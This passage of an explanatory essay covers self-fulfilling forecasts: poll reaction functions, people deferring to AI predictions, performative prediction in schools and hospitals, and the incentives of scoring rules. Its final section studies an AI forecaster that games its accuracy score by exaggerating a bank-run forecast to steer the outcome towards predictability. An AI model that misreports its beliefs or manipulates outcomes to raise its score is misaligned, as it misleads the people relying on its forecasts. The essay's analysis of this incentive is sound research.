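When people follow the crowd, there may be several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose many voters like a small party but will vote for it only if they think it has a chance. The party gets 10% of the vote if a pollster forecasts 20% or less, and 50% if she forecasts 40% or more. Between those two forecasts, its vote rises linearly. Forecasts of 10% and 50% both come true when announced. So does a forecast of 30%, but only if it is exact. If she announces 31%, the party gets 32%, and if she keeps revising her forecast to match the latest result, the result rises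 to 34%, 38%, 46% and then 50%.

The table gives the result of each announcement in the three examples, with forecasts that come true in bold.

| Announced share | Sympathy for the underdog | Complacent supporters | Small party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 60% | **10%** |
| 30% | 64% | 60% | **30%** |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | **50%** |
| 58.3% | **58.3%** | 52% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 52% | 50% |

A pollster who knows how the small party's voters react can decide how well it does and be right whichever result she picks.

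Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" (such as depositors in a bank run) and people who do the opposite "hermits" (such as drivers trying to avoid traffic jams). In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistaken forecast. If there are enough hermits, a forecaster who could make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one, even without knowing how many people will believe her. If everyone is a tracker, her credibility matters most. When they all believe her, her public prediction can come true even if no correct private prediction was possible.

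### Do forecasts change votes?

The two-point drop in the underdog example would take quite a large reaction. One in thirty of the candidate's supporters would have to switch sides, or about 8% of them would have to stay at home while everyone on the other side still voted.

News coverage of American elections has shifted from individual polls towards forecasts of each candidate's chance of winning. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, found in experiments that these forecasts make people more certain of the result, confuse many of them and reduce turnout.

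Readers may confuse a candidate's chance of winning with their share of the vote. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 55% in a two-way race, with a standard error of four points, the candidate's chance of winning is about 89%. A reader who mistakes 89% for the expected vote share may see little reason to vote. Before the 2022 French presidential election, people who saw projected vote shares became better at estimating each candidate's vote, while people who saw probabilities of winning became worse.

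In one of the experiments, as Pew Research Center describes it, 1,171 people from an online panel played several rounds of an economic game with incentives designed to resemble those of voters. The game measures what people do, which is better than asking whether they plan to vote. But people also vote out of habit or duty, or because their friends do, and these reasons may keep them voting in real elections even when the result looks certain.

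Westwood and colleagues also examined survey data from the 2016 presidential election. Democrats and independents were unusually confident that the result would be decisive, and people who were confident of this were less likely to report having voted. Since forecasts seem to have more effect on the candidate who is ahead, they ask whether forecast coverage helped Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton. The survey data can't show whether it did, because confident people may differ from other voters in many ways.

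Field experiments in real elections have found smaller effects. Before the 2010 elections for US state governors, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, showed some voters polls suggesting a close race and others a clear lead. The polls changed what people believed about the race but had no detectable effect on whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. These results may be compatible with those of Westwood and colleagues, who mainly studied chances of winning rather than ordinary polls.

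A small overall effect may also hide larger reactions in opposite directions that partly cancel out. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) links shifts towards the leading party to quick rules of thumb, and shifts towards the trailing party to concern for fairness.

Reaction functions in large elections are therefore probably fairly flat. If the underdog effect were a tenth as strong as in the example, announcing 60% would lead to a result of 59.8%, and the pollster could reasonably ignore the difference. But in a very close race, even an effect that small could change who wins.

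Hearing arguments can affect people much more than hearing a bare forecast, which contains no argument. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions.

### Reacting to being predicted

People may react more strongly to a prediction about themselves. In most of Naito and Shirado's two-box experiments, participants chose before learning what the AI had supposedly predicted. They knew only that its prediction had already determined whether the second box held three dollars or nothing. In the comparison groups, a random device determined what the box held.

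| Study | Participants | Source of the prediction | Chose only the second box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | None (random wheel) | 26.0% |
| | | AI | 41.0% |
| 2 | 601 | None (random generator) | 15.3% |
| | | AI | 45.0% |
| | | AI, after a chat | 42.0% |
| 3 | 303 | None | 10.6% |
| | | AI | 26.7% |
| | | Human expert | 36.6% |

Across the first two studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of taking only the second box by 3.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. The odds roughly doubled in Study 1, from 26:74 to 41:59, and roughly quadrupled in Study 2, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

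About 43% of participants in the AI groups took only the second box, and each of them gave up a dollar by doing so. If the AI always predicts that people will take one box, the two boxes together hold $4, so on average participants in these groups lose 10.7% of what they could have earned. If it always predicts that people will take both, the boxes hold only $1 and the average loss is 42.9%.

Some participants in Study 2 first chatted with a version of GPT-4.1, which asked about an expensive purchase they had made and their attitude to luck. It was instructed to end by telling them that it knew what they would do. The chat made no detectable difference, and telling people that an AI had predicted their choice was enough to produce the effect.

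In one of the imagined situations in Study 3, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction about whether you will go to interviews elsewhere. Another company then invites you to an interview. Turning it down can't affect the first company's decision, but some participants turned it down anyway. Human experts' predictions had a somewhat larger effect than the AI's, so people seem to defer to authoritative predictors in general, not only to AI.

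Naito and Shirado suggest that participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted, as evidential decision theory recommends. Participants in the AI groups of Study 2 did think the AI was better than chance, although they had no information about its accuracy. On average, they guessed it would match their choice about 62% of the time.

But 62% isn't enough to justify the choice, even on the evidential theory. Taking only the second box would be worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86, compared with $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14 for taking both. Taking one box is better only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants who took only the second box also weren't significantly more confident in the AI than those who took both. Naito and Shirado therefore add a second factor, how strongly people expect to act as they anticipated they would. They estimated this from the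 choices it was meant to explain, rather than measuring it for each person.

Participants' comments suggest other motives too. Some who took only the second box said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI had predicted, though if they had guessed its prediction correctly, the box was empty.

In the five-round study described earlier, the AI's apparent accuracy rose because people adapted to its predictions. Even so, in the group whose prediction was always "both boxes", 30.6% still took only the second box in the last round, twice the rate in Study 2 when there was no prediction. The overall figures imply that about half of the other group did the same. Participants' own estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%.

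By Biggs's test, the prediction affected what people did, since the opposite prediction led to different behaviour. Learning probably caused some of the difference, but the other group could also have earned an extra dollar every round by taking both boxes, and their behaviour hardly changed.

### When every AI gives the same answer

If an AI gives millions of people the same answer to the same question, the effect may be much the same as publishing that answer, even though each person receives it privately. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested how similar the forecasts of different AI models are, and whether human forecasters have moved towards them.

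Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and measured each model's error as its forecast minus the outcome. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The outcomes were already known, so the models might have learned some of them in training, but the average correlation between models was 0.78 when Spiro excluded the 154 questions where this seemed most likely.

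The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how far the models share a bias. When an event that all the forecasters thought unlikely happens, their errors are all large and in the same direction, even if they made their forecasts independently. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without favouring yes or no. But all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so they shared at least one bias.

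Whatever its cause, a correlation this high means that consulting several models adds little. Under the standard formula for equally accurate forecasters, averaging three models is only about as good as averaging 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro's own estimate is 1.3.)

To see whether people had followed the models, Spiro used 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecast on each question shortly before the launch with its forecast from February 2023 onwards. The community had moved towards the models' forecasts, but it had also moved towards the truth, as forecasters normally do when they get more information. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that a model forecast ten points above the community's raised the community's forecast by 0.23 points, which was not statistically distinguishable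 from zero (*p* = 0.36).

If the true effect were that size, the test would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The data are compatible with both no effect and an effect about three times as large as the estimate.

The people in the test also had little reason to copy an AI, because the Metaculus community's Brier score was 0.084, much better than the best model's 0.161. Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025, so they aren't the forecasts someone could have got from ChatGPT in early 2023. The result may not apply to less experienced people who consult much stronger models today.

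People and models can also make similar mistakes without recently influencing each other. Before ChatGPT, the community's average errors across five topics already correlated at 0.87 with the models' errors. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, though five topics are too few to be sure. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro would have expected the opposite if forecasters were copying the models, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

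In Naito and Shirado's task, the prediction decided how much money was in the box, so it made some sense for participants to try to guess the prediction. Metaculus forecasters are in a very different position because they have to be right about an event that the models' answers probably won't affect.

When an outcome depends on what people expect, the accuracy of AI forecasts can depend on whether the models agree. Suppose that everyone who might vote for a small party asks an AI what share of the vote it will get. If half of them hear 10% and half hear 50%, and each reacts to the answer they heard, the party gets about 30% and both forecasts are wrong. If they all hear the same forecast, whether 10% or 50%, the party gets that share.

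## Risk scores that change the people they score: performative prediction

Banks, hospitals and schools often use statistical models that make a separate forecast for each person, and then treat people differently depending on the forecast. For example, a bank may charge more interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes it harder for them to repay. Developers build these models from records of past cases, but once an institution uses a model, the new records partly reflect the model's effects.

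Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, adapted the standard mathematics of machine learning to allow for this.

### A school that acts on its forecasts

Suppose a school offers extra teaching before a final exam and gives more of it to pupils who seem likely to pass, because it thinks the others wouldn't benefit. For pupils with a certain set of grades, the chance of passing is 0.3 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the chance that the school's model predicts. If the model predicts 0, they get no extra teaching and 30% pass. If it predicts 1, they get as much as they can use and 80% pass.

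Developers normally assume that their data come from a source the model can't affect. They choose the model with the lowest average error, or loss, on past data and expect it to do about as well on new data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replace the fixed source with a distribution map, written D(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the settings that define a model and D(*θ*) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using that model. For the school, *θ* is the number *p*, and the distribution map gives the share of pupils who pass when the model announces *p*. The reaction function of an election poll is also a simple distribution map.

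A distribution map can also cover changes in people's features, the facts about them that go into the model. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) imagine a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict how well a student will do.

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the distribution that its own use produces:

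PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from D(*θ*).

In this formula, *z* is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, such as squared error. The model's settings appear twice because they affect both the forecasts and what happens to people.

### Retraining

When a model's forecasts stop matching the data, developers usually retrain it on newer data. Suppose the school announces a forecast of 0 from its first model. If 30% of the pupils then pass the exam, the retrained model's forecast for the next year is 0.3. The school announces that, 45% pass, and the school retrains the model again, and so on.

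| Announced chance | Share who pass | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.270 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.255 |
| 0.525 | 0.5625 | 0.248 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.200 |

Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.6. A model that predicts 0.6 is performatively stable, because retraining it on the results gives the same model. For a single forecast like this one, the stable point is also the self-consistent forecast whose existence economists proved in 1954.

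Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*.

The sensitivity *ε* measures how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. The strong convexity *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model for a given set of data. If it curves sharply, a small change in the data won't move the best model far. The smoothness *β* measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. Retraining converges if *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*.

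For the school, raising the announced chance by 0.1 raises the pass rate by 0.05, so *ε* = 0.5. With squared error, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the condition is 0.5 < 1, which is true. The theorem also shows that after *k* rounds, the distance from the stable model is at most (*εβ*/*γ*)^*k* times the original distance. For the school that is 0.5^*k*, which matches the halving in the table.

In the small-party example, the reaction function had a slope of 2 in the middle, so *ε* was 2 and the pollster's corrections moved the forecast away from 30%. Retraining may also fail to converge if the loss function is not strongly convex or not smooth.

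Cut-offs cause particular trouble because they can keep retraining from settling on a stable prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and provides follow-up care to those at high risk. Suppose 40% of a group would return without follow-up and 10% would return with it, and the hospital offers it to anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. If the model predicts 40%, the hospital provides follow-up and only 10% return. The retrained model then predicts 10%, so the hospital withdraws follow-up and 40% return. The predictions keep alternating between 40% and 10%, and patients lose effective care with every second model.

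### Why announcing certainty scores better

The last row of the school's table has the lowest error, although its forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points. The expected squared error is still the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, plus the uncertainty of the outcome, but here the forecast can change that uncertainty. Announcing 0.6 gives 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Announcing 1 gives 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Exaggerating adds 0.04 to the error through the wrong forecast, but removes 0.08 by making the result easier to predict.

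For this reaction function, the performative risk simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1*p*. It falls steadily as the announced chance rises, and nothing special happens at 0.6. Announcing 1 has the lowest performative risk, so it is performatively optimal. (Under the logarithmic score, announcing certainty would be disastrous, because some pupils still fail.)

A school at the stable point wouldn't discover this from its records. If it tested a forecast of 1 on last year's pupils, of whom 60% passed, the error would be 0.40, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. They divide the change in performative risk into learning (fitting the existing data better) and steering (changing the data to make it easier to predict). Switching from 0.6 to 1 raises the error on the existing data by 0.16, but steering lowers the error by 0.20.

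In this example, steering helps the pupils. But suppose the same numbers describe a bank, and *p* is the chance that a customer will default. If the bank predicts certain default, it charges very high interest rates, and 80% of customers default instead of 60%. The bank's forecasts score better for the same reason. Squared error doesn't measure whether steering helps or harms people.

When forecasts cover more than one group of people, minimizing error can mean pushing the groups apart. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but the same mathematics could describe two groups of pupils. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of the other would pass if forecasts had no effect. If forecasts above one half help and forecasts below one half discourage, with a sensitivity of 0.2, the stable forecasts are 75% and 25%, and both are correct. The optimal forecasts are about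 83% and 17%, although the true chances are then 77% and 23%. They reduce the average squared error only from 0.188 to 0.183, and they do so by exaggerating the difference between the groups and widening it.

The conflict is smaller when people react less. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close to each other. If the school's pass rate were 0.57 + 0.05*p*, the stable forecast would still be 0.6, and the optimal one would be about 0.606.

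When the effect is large, developers can try to minimise performative risk directly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) identifies conditions under which the performative risk is convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point. The paper also proposes estimating the distribution map and then finding the best model for it. If the school knew that the pass rate was a linear function of the forecast, it could estimate the map from its first two years. Announcing 0 gave 30% and announcing 0.3 gave 45%, so announcing 1 should give 80%.

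That conclusion depends heavily on the straight line continuing beyond anything the school has tried. It also assumes that the school can give every pupil more teaching. If the number of teaching hours is fixed, announcing certainty for every pupil won't make that possible, and the improvement may disappear.

### Calibrated forecasts that tell you nothing

Retraining may fail when institutions use cut-offs. But Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however abruptly people react, as long as the forecasts affect outcomes and not features.

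The proof starts with a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. In one method, the forecaster adds up her past errors before each forecast, giving most weight to cases that resemble the present one. Suppose events happened too often when she forecast about 40% and too rarely when she forecast about 60%. Her weighted errors then cancel out at some forecast between the two, and she announces that forecast. If they don't cancel out at any forecast, she announces 0% or 100%, whichever will offset her past errors.

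The opponent can't make the forecaster's errors build up quickly in one direction, whatever he does next. People who react to forecasts are no harder to deal with than this opponent, so the method works for them too. It only requires the weights to vary smoothly, and the forecaster chooses the weights.

To forecast without further updating, she picks one of her earlier forecasting rules at random for each forecast. Her calibration error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so 100 times as many cases make it about ten times smaller. The error shrinks about as fast as it does when forecasts don't affect outcomes.

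Calibrated forecasts may still be almost useless. In Perdomo's example, announcing *p* makes the true chance *p* + 0.01 if *p* is at most one half, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast matches the chance it produces. But a forecaster can alternate at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it. The event then happens 51% of the time after the lower forecast and about 49% of the time after the higher one, so its average frequency is almost exactly what she announced. She therefore passes a calibration test that groups nearly identical forecasts together.

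Her forecasts explain none of the variance in the outcome, since she always says about 50% and the event happens half the time. Her expected squared error is about 0.25, nearly the worst available. If she announced 0, the event would happen 1% of the time and her error would be 0.01. Announcing 1 would give the same error. The man at the edge of the chasm has almost the same reaction function, and he also scored worst at 50%.

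Perdomo also proves that calibrated forecasts of this kind are performatively stable. The forecaster's own data therefore give her no reason to change, even though two much better forecasts are available.

It would be odd for her to simply choose one of them. If the event is a patient's death, announcing 0 and announcing 1 are equally accurate, but announcing 1 leads to nearly every patient dying. Perdomo suggests rethinking what forecasts are for, and notes that a loss function can include the outcome as well as the forecast's accuracy. That seems right, but someone then has to decide which outcomes are good, a decision developers can avoid when they measure only accuracy.

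### Accurate models that harm patients

Performative risk compares models with one another. As *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out, the 2020 framework doesn't include the case where nobody uses a model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. In medicine, that effect often matters most.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with a good chance of surviving six months. Its model correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it was helping.

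The numbers might look like this, with equally many patients in each group.

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |

Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because patients with fast-growing tumours are now dying sooner.

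A risk model's AUC can fall because doctors used its predictions to prevent the outcome. Suppose doctors use a model to identify people with a 30% risk of a heart attack and give them preventive drugs that reduce their risk to 15%, while everyone else's risk stays at 10%. The two groups' risks are now much closer, so the model's scores are worse at separating people who will have a heart attack from people who won't, and its AUC falls. If the hospital withdrew the model for that reason, it would lose the reduction in heart attacks.

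To interpret a change in AUC, the hospital needs to know which patients it treated before. Suppose a treatment helps everyone, and the hospital now gives it only to patients with a good prognosis. The AUC rises if the hospital used to treat nobody, because those patients now do better, but it also rises if the hospital used to treat everybody, because the other patients now do worse.

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal a change, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A model that improves care should therefore become miscalibrated.

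This makes retraining risky. If the hospital retrains its model, the new one will predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the hospital will continue to withhold radiotherapy. The new model will be calibrated and performatively stable, so the miscalibration that was the only warning sign will be gone.

Withholding a treatment because of a prediction also makes it harder to notice when the treatment improves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a rule under which patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival don't receive ECMO, a form of life support that oxygenates blood outside the body. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can prevent doctors from learning even when it doesn't change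 the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death looks the same as one they could have prevented.

The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a simple case: the model uses one yes-or-no feature, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They used simulations, not patient records, to test how often the problem arises, so their work shows that harm can go unnoticed but not how common this is in practice. Fybish and Susnjak, however, cite evidence from real resuscitation decisions that self-fulfilling predictions affect survival.

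Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors can use a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients, which directly measures the model's harm or benefit. They find that guidance from American and European medical regulators focuses instead on monitoring how well models predict.

### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

From 2012, Wisconsin gave every public middle school student a predicted chance of finishing high school on time. The system used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size. School counsellors could look up the predictions and decide whom to help. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) analysed nearly a decade of the system's data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

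The predictions were accurate. About 97% of students in the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% in the high-risk group. But the system was meant to help the high-risk students graduate. If the help had worked perfectly, both groups would have graduated at similar rates and the system would have looked inaccurate.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues estimated whether the label helped by comparing students just on either side of the state's cut-offs between risk groups. These students are very similar, so any sudden difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the label. Being in the higher-risk group appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the label may have helped a fair amount or not at all.

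Even a precise estimate of zero would have been hard to interpret, because a label can't help a student if the school has nothing to offer. The state encouraged schools to concentrate on high-risk students, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state didn't prescribe what schools should do or systematically record what they did.

Similar systems have also had little effect in randomised trials. In one trial that Perdomo, Britton and colleagues describe, the US Department of Education randomly chose about half of 73 schools, with roughly 38,000 students in all, to introduce an early-warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the system had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. Another trial in 41 schools had similar results after two years. Neither trial ran long enough to show much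 about graduation.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues doubt that Wisconsin needed individual predictions. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The individual scores were slightly more accurate than predictions based on school and district information, but the two methods identified groups of students who were about equally suitable for help.

### Measuring what a prediction did

The exam forecasts show why it is hard to measure a prediction's effect from ordinary records. Suppose the school always announces 0.6 for the same kind of pupil, and 60% pass. Because the school has seen what happens at only one value of *p*, it can't tell whether the reaction function is 0.3 + 0.5*p*, forecasts have no effect, or every forecast fulfils itself.

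*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that this is a general problem. If a model always gives the same score to people with the same features, you can't use their records to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the features without further assumptions.

The most reliable solution is to vary the scores at random. If the school announced 0.5 for half of these pupils and 0.7 for the other half, 55% and 65% would pass, which reveals the slope of 0.5. Smaller changes affect pupils less but require more data. If the school halved the gap between the two scores, it would need about four times as many pupils to estimate the slope equally precisely. Randomizing also means deliberately treating some people worse. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that a lender would have to assign interest rates at random, which regulation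 doesn't currently allow.

They identify two situations in which randomness isn't necessary. One is when a model sorts people into a few categories, as in Wisconsin, because the prediction then changes suddenly at the boundary. The other is when the model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose pass rates would rise in a straight line with grades if nobody announced any forecasts, but the model's scores rise in a curve. Any matching curve in the pass rates must then come from the scores.

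Both methods need the effects of features and scores to add together, unless the developer only wants to know what happens near a boundary. All three approaches also assume that one person's score doesn't affect anyone else. That is doubtful in a school with a fixed number of teaching hours, where moving one pupil up the list moves another down.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census data to which they added simulated reactions. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from people's features and the first model's predictions. When one of the three conditions held, the second model could accurately forecast what would happen if someone replaced the first model. When none held, using the first model's predictions made its forecasts worse. They therefore recommend recording every prediction alongside the outcome, which few public datasets do.

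Past decisions to ignore a model may provide some evidence too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor predicted outcome. But doctors probably made those exceptions for patients who seemed stronger than their scores implied, so their outcomes could make the treatment look better than it is.

Very little of the theory has been tested outside simulation. In a 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study that had deployed a series of different models to map how real data change in response. Most experiments use invented data or, like the census study, add an invented reaction to real data. The few studies with real reactions mostly concern predictions that change people's outcomes but not their features.

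The reasons are largely practical. An institution learns how people react only to the models it has used, so finding the optimal one may require trying many. The basic theory also assumes that people finish reacting before anyone collects the next round of data. Drivers respond to a traffic forecast within hours, but loan applicants may take years to change their finances, and a bank can't easily keep its model unchanged for that long.

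## An AI that forecasts a bank run: what scoring for accuracy rewards

A risk score mostly affects the person it describes, but a newspaper's forecast of a bank run can affect all the bank's depositors at once, as the rumour did in Merton's story. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine an AI that makes this forecast, knows how readers will react, and chooses the report it expects to score best.

If the AI announces a probability *p*, the chance of a run becomes

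*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The part after the minus sign is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so those three forecasts are self-consistent. Forecasts between 10% and 60% turn out too high, because they reassure some depositors, while forecasts between 60% and 90% turn out too low.

The AI's score is 1 minus twice the squared error. This is the Brier score reversed, so higher is better and a perfect forecast gets 1.

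| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement makes a run about 95% likely, so the forecast is about five percentage points too high. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be correct if announced, and they score the same, even though the bank would probably survive the first and probably be ruined by the second.

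Forecasting with certainty that there will be a run scores better than forecasting with certainty that there won't be one only because the tipping point happens to be at 60%. If it were at 40%, the AI would score best by announcing that there would certainly be no run.

Switching to the logarithmic score changes the AI's report more than it helps the bank. The report with the best expected score is now about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely.

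### Accuracy and predictability

The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed in 2007 that for every strictly proper rule, a graph of an honest forecaster's expected score against the true probability bends upwards. For the score in the table, the graph is a bowl with height *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.5 in the middle and 1 at either end.

A forecaster who announces *p* in effect chooses the straight line that touches the bowl at *p*. Her expected score is the height of that line at the true probability. The line is below the bowl everywhere except at *p*, so if she can't change the true probability, she does best by announcing it. If her report does change the true probability, she can also gain by pushing that probability up the side of the bowl, towards 0% or 100%.

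Scoring for accuracy gives the AI an incentive to make the world more predictable, which is why a forecast of 60% scores so badly in the bank example despite being correct. In general, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two other self-consistent ones never scores best.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier and less technical version of the paper, shows that a strictly proper rule can favour whichever outcome its designer likes. One such rule gives the AI a one-point bonus if there is no run, and subtracts the squared error of its forecast either way. An AI that couldn't affect the bank would report the same number with or without the bonus. In the bank example, the best report becomes about 2%, and the chance of a run falls to about 8%. The forecast is still wrong, but depositors would much prefer it. But the designer has to decide beforehand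 which outcome is better, which is easy for bank runs and hard for many other questions.

How much the incentive matters depends on what the forecaster can influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the extreme example that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. A newspaper column wouldn't give an AI nearly enough power to act on that, but the small effects of many forecasts may add up.

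### Why the honest forecast almost never wins

The bank has three self-consistent forecasts, but the same problem can arise when there is only one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function for which that probability is the only self-consistent forecast and some other report scores better.

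The proof starts with a world in which every forecast comes true, as with the leap across the chasm. There, 90% scores 0.82 and 60% scores only 0.52. If the effect is slightly weaker, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.06 + 0.9*p*, only 60% is self-consistent. But announcing 90% produces a chance of 87% and a score of 0.77, still far above the 0.52 for 60%. The same argument works for every strictly proper rule, because the curve of score against forecast in the first world always bends upwards.

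Such cases are also typical. Suppose the AI in the original bank example raises its forecast from 90% to 91%. The actual chance rises to 90.6%, so the forecast is off by less than half a point. Because the scoring rule squares the error, this lowers the AI's score by only about 0.00003. The more predictable outcome raises the score by about 0.01, over 300 times as much. The penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny at any self-consistent forecast, so the AI can almost always raise its score by exaggerating slightly.

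The exceptions are forecasts at which a small change has no effect on the outcome, or at which the curve is flat, as the bowl is at 50%. If someone drew a smooth reaction function at random, under fairly mild conditions the chance of hitting an exception would be zero. (The theorem doesn't cover reports of exactly 0% or 100%, which can be both self-consistent and optimal, as they were for the leaper.)

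The earlier version compares the AI to a trader. Suppose she owns 100 tickets that each pay $1 if the bank fails. Another ticket is worth 90 cents, but buying it at 95 cents would alarm others enough to raise the chance of failure by one percentage point. She would lose a few cents on the new ticket and gain about a dollar on the tickets she already has. Anyone who took the price she paid as a sign of her beliefs would be misled.

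### Choosing a better scoring rule

When the best report is between 0 and 1, its error is

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × *g*(*p*) / *g*′(*p*).

Here *f*′(*p*) is the forecaster's influence, or how much the true probability moves per small change in her report. The slope of the curve, *g*(*p*), measures how much she gains from a more extreme outcome, and *g*′(*p*) measures how heavily errors are penalized. So the error is small if she has little influence or if the penalty for errors is large relative to the reward for predictability.

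The ratio *g*/*g*′ is at most 0.5 in absolute value for the quadratic score and about 0.22 for the logarithmic score. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by a quarter of a point, the best report can therefore be wrong by up to 12.5 points under the quadratic score and about 5.5 under the logarithmic score.

For a yes-or-no question, a designer can make the error as small as she likes by using a rule whose slope grows exponentially, *g*(*p*) = *e*^(*Kp*). The ratio of *g* to its derivative is then 1/*K* everywhere. Suppose raising the forecast by one percentage point changes the event's chance by half a point, and she wants the error to stay within one point. She needs *K* = 50, and a mistake near 67% then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much as an equally large mistake near 50%. A human forecaster would have very little money at stake on some questions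 and a fortune on others, and an AI might learn very little about events with a chance near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a strong guarantee has this defect.

The exponential rule also strongly favours one correct answer, which is always the highest self-consistent forecast. For a large enough *K*, the bank AI would therefore report slightly more than 90%. Reversing the rule would make the AI report slightly less than 10%.

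With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error in the forecast. Suppose the bank might survive, fail or merge with a rival. The curve of honest scores becomes a surface, with contour lines joining forecasts that would score equally well if they were correct. Where these lines are almost straight, a forecaster can shift her report along them with little penalty. If people react to that shift in a way that makes the outcome more predictable, she gains by misreporting. When the forecast has little influence, the error that no rule can prevent shrinks only in proportion to that influence.

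### How large the errors might be

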